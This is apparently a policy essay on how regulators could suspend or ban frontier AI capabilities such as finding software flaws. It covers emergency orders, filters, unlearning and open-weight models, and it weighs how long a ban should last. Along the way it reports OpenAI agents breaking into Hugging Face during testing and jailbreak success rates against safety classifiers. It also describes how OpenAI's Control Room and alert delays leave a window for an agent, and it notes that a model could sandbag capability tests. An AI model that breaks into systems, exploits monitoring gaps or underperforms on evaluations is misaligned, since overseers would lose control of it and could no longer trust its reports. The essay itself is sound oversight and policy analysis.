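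A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and can do so without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued without that hearing expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. The FTC Act lets the FTC ask for a temporary restraining order against a company that it believes is breaking the law. Because courts can act this quickly, the need for speed justifies letting officials act without a judge for hours or a few days, but not for weeks.

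A law could allow officials to suspend a model at once, require them to give written reasons, and end the suspension after perhaps three days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would need technical advice and, in some cases, a closed hearing for secret evidence. Neither California's announcement nor the outline of the SAFE AI Act mentions such a deadline.

How quickly a model can be suspended also depends on how well the company has prepared. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations write down who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else stops working, and then rehearse the shutdown. California's recommendations would make developers prepare verified shutdown procedures. Without such procedures, officials could sign an order in minutes, but compliance could be delayed while engineers worked out how to shut the model down.

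## Can one capability be switched off, and for how long?

Rite Aid could switch off face matching alone because its tills, pharmacy records and ordinary cameras didn't depend on it. A general-purpose model has no separate part for finding software flaws. It finds them by reading code, working out what the programmer intended and noticing where the program could do something else, and it does much the same to fix a bug. A developer can still sell the skill separately. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November 2026, as a separate product. An authority could easily ban that product, but OpenAI's general models would probably keep much of the same skill. Even face matching may become harder to isolate, because a general model that accepts pictures may be able to compare faces.

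### Options from narrow to broad

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways of restricting a released model into five groups. A developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, which features it has or what people may use it for, or shut it down entirely. The paper advises companies, but an authority could order most of the same steps. The table applies six of them to a ban on finding software flaws.

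| Option | What it would mean here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or feature | The model can no longer run code or browse the web | It can still describe a flaw in words, and customers may connect tools of their own |
| Limit access to vetted users | Only approved security teams may use the model | Somebody has to choose the users and watch them |
| Block a region | Nobody in the authority's territory has access | Users can disguise their location |
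| Filter requests and answers | Software blocks anything that looks like an attack | It misses some attacks and blocks some harmless work |
| Train the capability out | The developer alters the model itself | The skill may come back with further training |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody has access | Every harmless use stops too |

Vetting works best when the developer knows its customers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify. Even a short list of partners can lead to a dispute, as Anthropic's choices for Mythos 5 did.

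Regional blocks suit harms to the user, such as the loss of privacy that worried the Garante. They are much less useful against hacking, because someone outside the region can still attack a computer inside it.

The taxonomy also includes limits on the number of requests. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a company lowers the hourly limit after people use its model to run a political destabilisation campaign, but exempts customers such as emergency services. Such a limit reduces harm that depends on volume, but it would do less against hacking, where a single working attack may be enough.

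The examples of withdrawal available in 2023 were small. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once customers had built them into their own systems. The case of Fable 5 did not really test this concern, because it too had been on sale for only three days.

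### How well filters hold

A filter checks a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested this approach on questions about weapons. The researchers wrote down which kinds of request were acceptable, had a language model generate examples of each kind, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. They then tried 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent of the time against the protected one. The protection made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests and raised its running costs by 23.7 per cent.

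A 4.4 per cent failure rate is low for a single request, but a persistent attacker can make many. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 90 per cent. The developer therefore also has to notice people who keep trying and close their accounts.

Weapons chemistry is fairly easy to filter because few customers need it. Requests to find flaws in code are harder to filter because they may come from an attacker or from the person responsible for securing the code. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 interrupts some harmless programming, and its success against the one technique Amazon had reported is weak evidence of how well it would work against a new one.

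### Training the skill out

Machine unlearning is meant to change the model so that it no longer needs a filter. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that training a model on human feedback, the usual way to make it safer, steers it away from dangerous answers but does not remove its ability to give them.

Methods designed to remove knowledge have had a similar problem. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and then tested them on the others. On the facts left out of retraining, the models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

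This weakness matters less for a time-limited ban, because the developer wants the capability back when the ban ends and would normally keep a copy of the original model. Customers cannot easily restore the capability if the altered model stays on the developer's servers and they cannot retrain it. The developer could restore it, so the order would also have to forbid that during the ban.

Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the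 request.

That method is of limited use for a ban, because a ban usually comes after training and the developer would have to train a new model from scratch. These models were also far smaller than a frontier model. Software is a harder case than biology, because a model can write good programs without knowing about biological viruses but can hardly do so without seeing code and the mistakes people make in it. No one appears to have publicly shown a frontier model losing its skill at finding software flaws while remaining equally good at programming.

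### Models that anyone can download

O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their plan because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains why. A developer can monitor and ban users and filter their requests only while it controls access to the model. Once the parameters are public, the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the parameters can often undo easily.

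Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model released during the Fable 5 shutdown. The model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that its successor, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test.

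Before a model is released, an authority can still forbid its developer to publish the parameters. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, which is a strong argument for acting early if the danger is that great. For less dangerous models, the authority would have to weigh the benefits of openness, which AISI says include private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research.

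After a developer releases a model's weights, an authority could still stop it from hosting the model or publishing a stronger version. This would punish the developer but leave every existing copy working. Open weights undermine bans on users far less than bans on suppliers. If the FTC bars a chain of shops from matching faces, the chain breaks the order whether it buys the software or downloads it.

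### Use inside the developer's own laboratory

A ban on selling a capability does not stop the developer from using it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a ban that covered only customers would not have prevented the attack.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company afterwards stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the jobs one by one and restarted those that met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. A willing company can evidently restrict internal use by function. OpenAI said the work caused "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring its models took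 about a fifth as much computing power as running them.

By November the company could also stop individual jobs quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system, or a person, decides that a job should stop and sends its identification number to Control Room.
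2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it does not, the software refuses the request.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions temporarily instead of checking them each time. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks all requests by default. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company says its public services have their own way to take a model offline.

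The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. An agent could do a lot in that hour. The newer system can pause some jobs automatically, which removes much of the wait. But stopping a model's output does not stop a program the model has already started on someone else's computer.

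Control Room also stops jobs rather than individual capabilities. To enforce a ban on finding software flaws, OpenAI would have to recognise which jobs involved looking for them or finding them. This is easier when a job's stated purpose is security testing than when an agent finds a flaw while writing ordinary code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, so it should have the data for such a check. An outside authority would depend on OpenAI to run the check.

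OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company never plans to release it. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI voluntarily pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached that level for hacking. It kept many Astra jobs paused but let some that met the stricter rules continue. A legal ban could have required a complete stop, but that would also have halted the tests OpenAI was using to check its safeguards. An order on internal use therefore needs an exception for safety testing, and someone outside the company to check that ordinary development does not continue labelled as safety testing.

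### How soon rivals catch up

A ban on one supplier keeps a dangerous capability from the public only until another supplier offers it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay for general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's parameters were released on 4 November. Other releases lagged by more, including Amazon's Ergo at 175 days. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

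The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months in October. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests of the same model, GLM-5.2. On short exercises it matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched only one released almost seven months earlier.

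AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. If the government had banned Mythos 5 for a year on 12 June, anyone could have downloaded a model with comparable results less than five months later. Attackers would have had it without the safeguards and vetting that Anthropic could apply.

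Closed rivals can catch up even faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model shared the top of Epoch AI's index, with a Google model close behind. These scores combine many skills, so the three companies may not have been equally good at every task an authority might want to ban.

### 90 days, one year or five years

The table compares three lengths of ban for the firm in the earlier examples, which earns $20 million a year from the capability. The third column assumes that customers who provided a quarter of its profit never return. The last two columns assume that the ban begins on the day the capability first goes on sale, that no closed rival has it, and that open-weight models stay as far behind as they were in late 2026.

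| Length of ban | Cost to the firm | Cost if a quarter of its profit never returns | Time before an open-weight model matches a general capability | Time before one matches a hacking capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $5 million | $54 million | The whole ban | The whole ban |
| 1 year | $19 million | $64 million | About 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 5 years | $79 million | $109 million | About 3 months | 6 to 7 months |

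If no customers leave for good, lengthening the ban from one year to five costs the firm another $60 million but does not extend the time the capability is unavailable. The extra four years can be justified as punishment or deterrence, or because this firm is careless. The third column probably overstates the cost of the shortest ban, since fewer customers would leave for good over 90 days than over five years.

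A ban's start date matters as much as its length, because the time open-weight models take to catch up is counted from the day the capability goes on sale. If an authority took seven months to investigate and settle a case, open-weight models might have caught up before the ban started, even in hacking. Only an emergency order is likely to come early enough to keep a frontier capability scarce.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A ban that also shut out defenders, as the June suspension did, would waste much of that time, so it is better to give vetted defenders access while everyone else waits.

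Rivals matter much less when the harm comes from how one firm behaves. Shoppers in a Rite Aid branch were safer without its face matching even if another chain used the same software, because the other chain did not use Rite Aid's watchlist. If a chatbot is banned for giving dangerous medical advice and its users move to a more careful competitor, the ban has worked. A long ban on a careless user or product can therefore protect people for years, whereas a ban meant to make a general capability unavailable soon stops working.

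But the competitor may be less careful. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $46 with GLM-5.2, so attackers had no financial reason to stay with a supplier that monitored them. A less careful rival might also lead other developers to lower their standards. According to AI News, OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

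Five years is also a long time in this field. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes research by the firm Lyptus Research, which measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. That time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At the same pace, it would grow by about 40 per cent during a 90-day ban, more than fourfold in a year and about 1,500-fold in five years. The last figure is unreliable because few trends last that long. But even with much slower growth, a skill that seemed alarming at the start of a five-year ban would be ordinary by the end, and the banned firm might be the only one forbidden to sell it.

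### What should end the ban?

A ban on a named model is the simplest kind to write, but it goes out of date the fastest. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and according to Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 was out by the start of September. A one-year ban that named only Fable 5 would have lost most of its effect within three months. Extending the ban to all successors would solve this, but it would also cover later models with better safeguards.

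An authority could instead forbid the firm to offer any model that passes a set mark on a capability test, run with the model's safeguards on. The test could use one of AISI's simulated networks, which requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that these would take a human expert about 20 hours. The order could cover any model that gets beyond a chosen step. New versions that did so would be banned automatically, while the firm could still offer weaker or better protected models.

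The outcome would often depend on the choice of test. AISI's networks have no human defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the skill, which is a reason to keep the exact tasks secret and change them often.

The same kind of test could end a ban once open-weight models had caught up. The authority would have to choose the test in advance. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AISI's short exercises but not on its longest published network attack, so a ban on selling Opus 4.6's hacking skills could have ended or continued depending on which result counted. Ending a ban early would seem unjust if the firm's misconduct was serious, but the authority could replace the rest of the term with a fine.

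An authority could also keep the ban in place until an agreed repair is made, as the Garante did when it suspended ChatGPT. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues included a version of this in which a model stays out of use until an independent review approves its return. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document their technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A reviewer might ask for the same documentation. OpenAI says it is still building towards a full safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An authority that demanded one today might have no agreed standard for judging it.

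Repairs can also be quick. OpenAI identified Astra as possibly critical on 7 August 2026, and by 23 October GPT-6 Astra was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic regained permission to offer Fable 5 in less than three weeks. If those repairs were good enough, longer restrictions would have added little safety, but such short interruptions may not deter a firm from taking the same risk again.

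Combining a minimum term with a required repair would deal with both problems. For a frontier model, an authority might ban the capability for at least 90 days and lift the ban only once an independent tester had confirmed the repair. The firm in the table would lose roughly $1.7 million for each month the ban lasted beyond the minimum. The authority would also need to review the ban at fixed intervals, because some faults may have no known repair, and the ban could otherwise become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.
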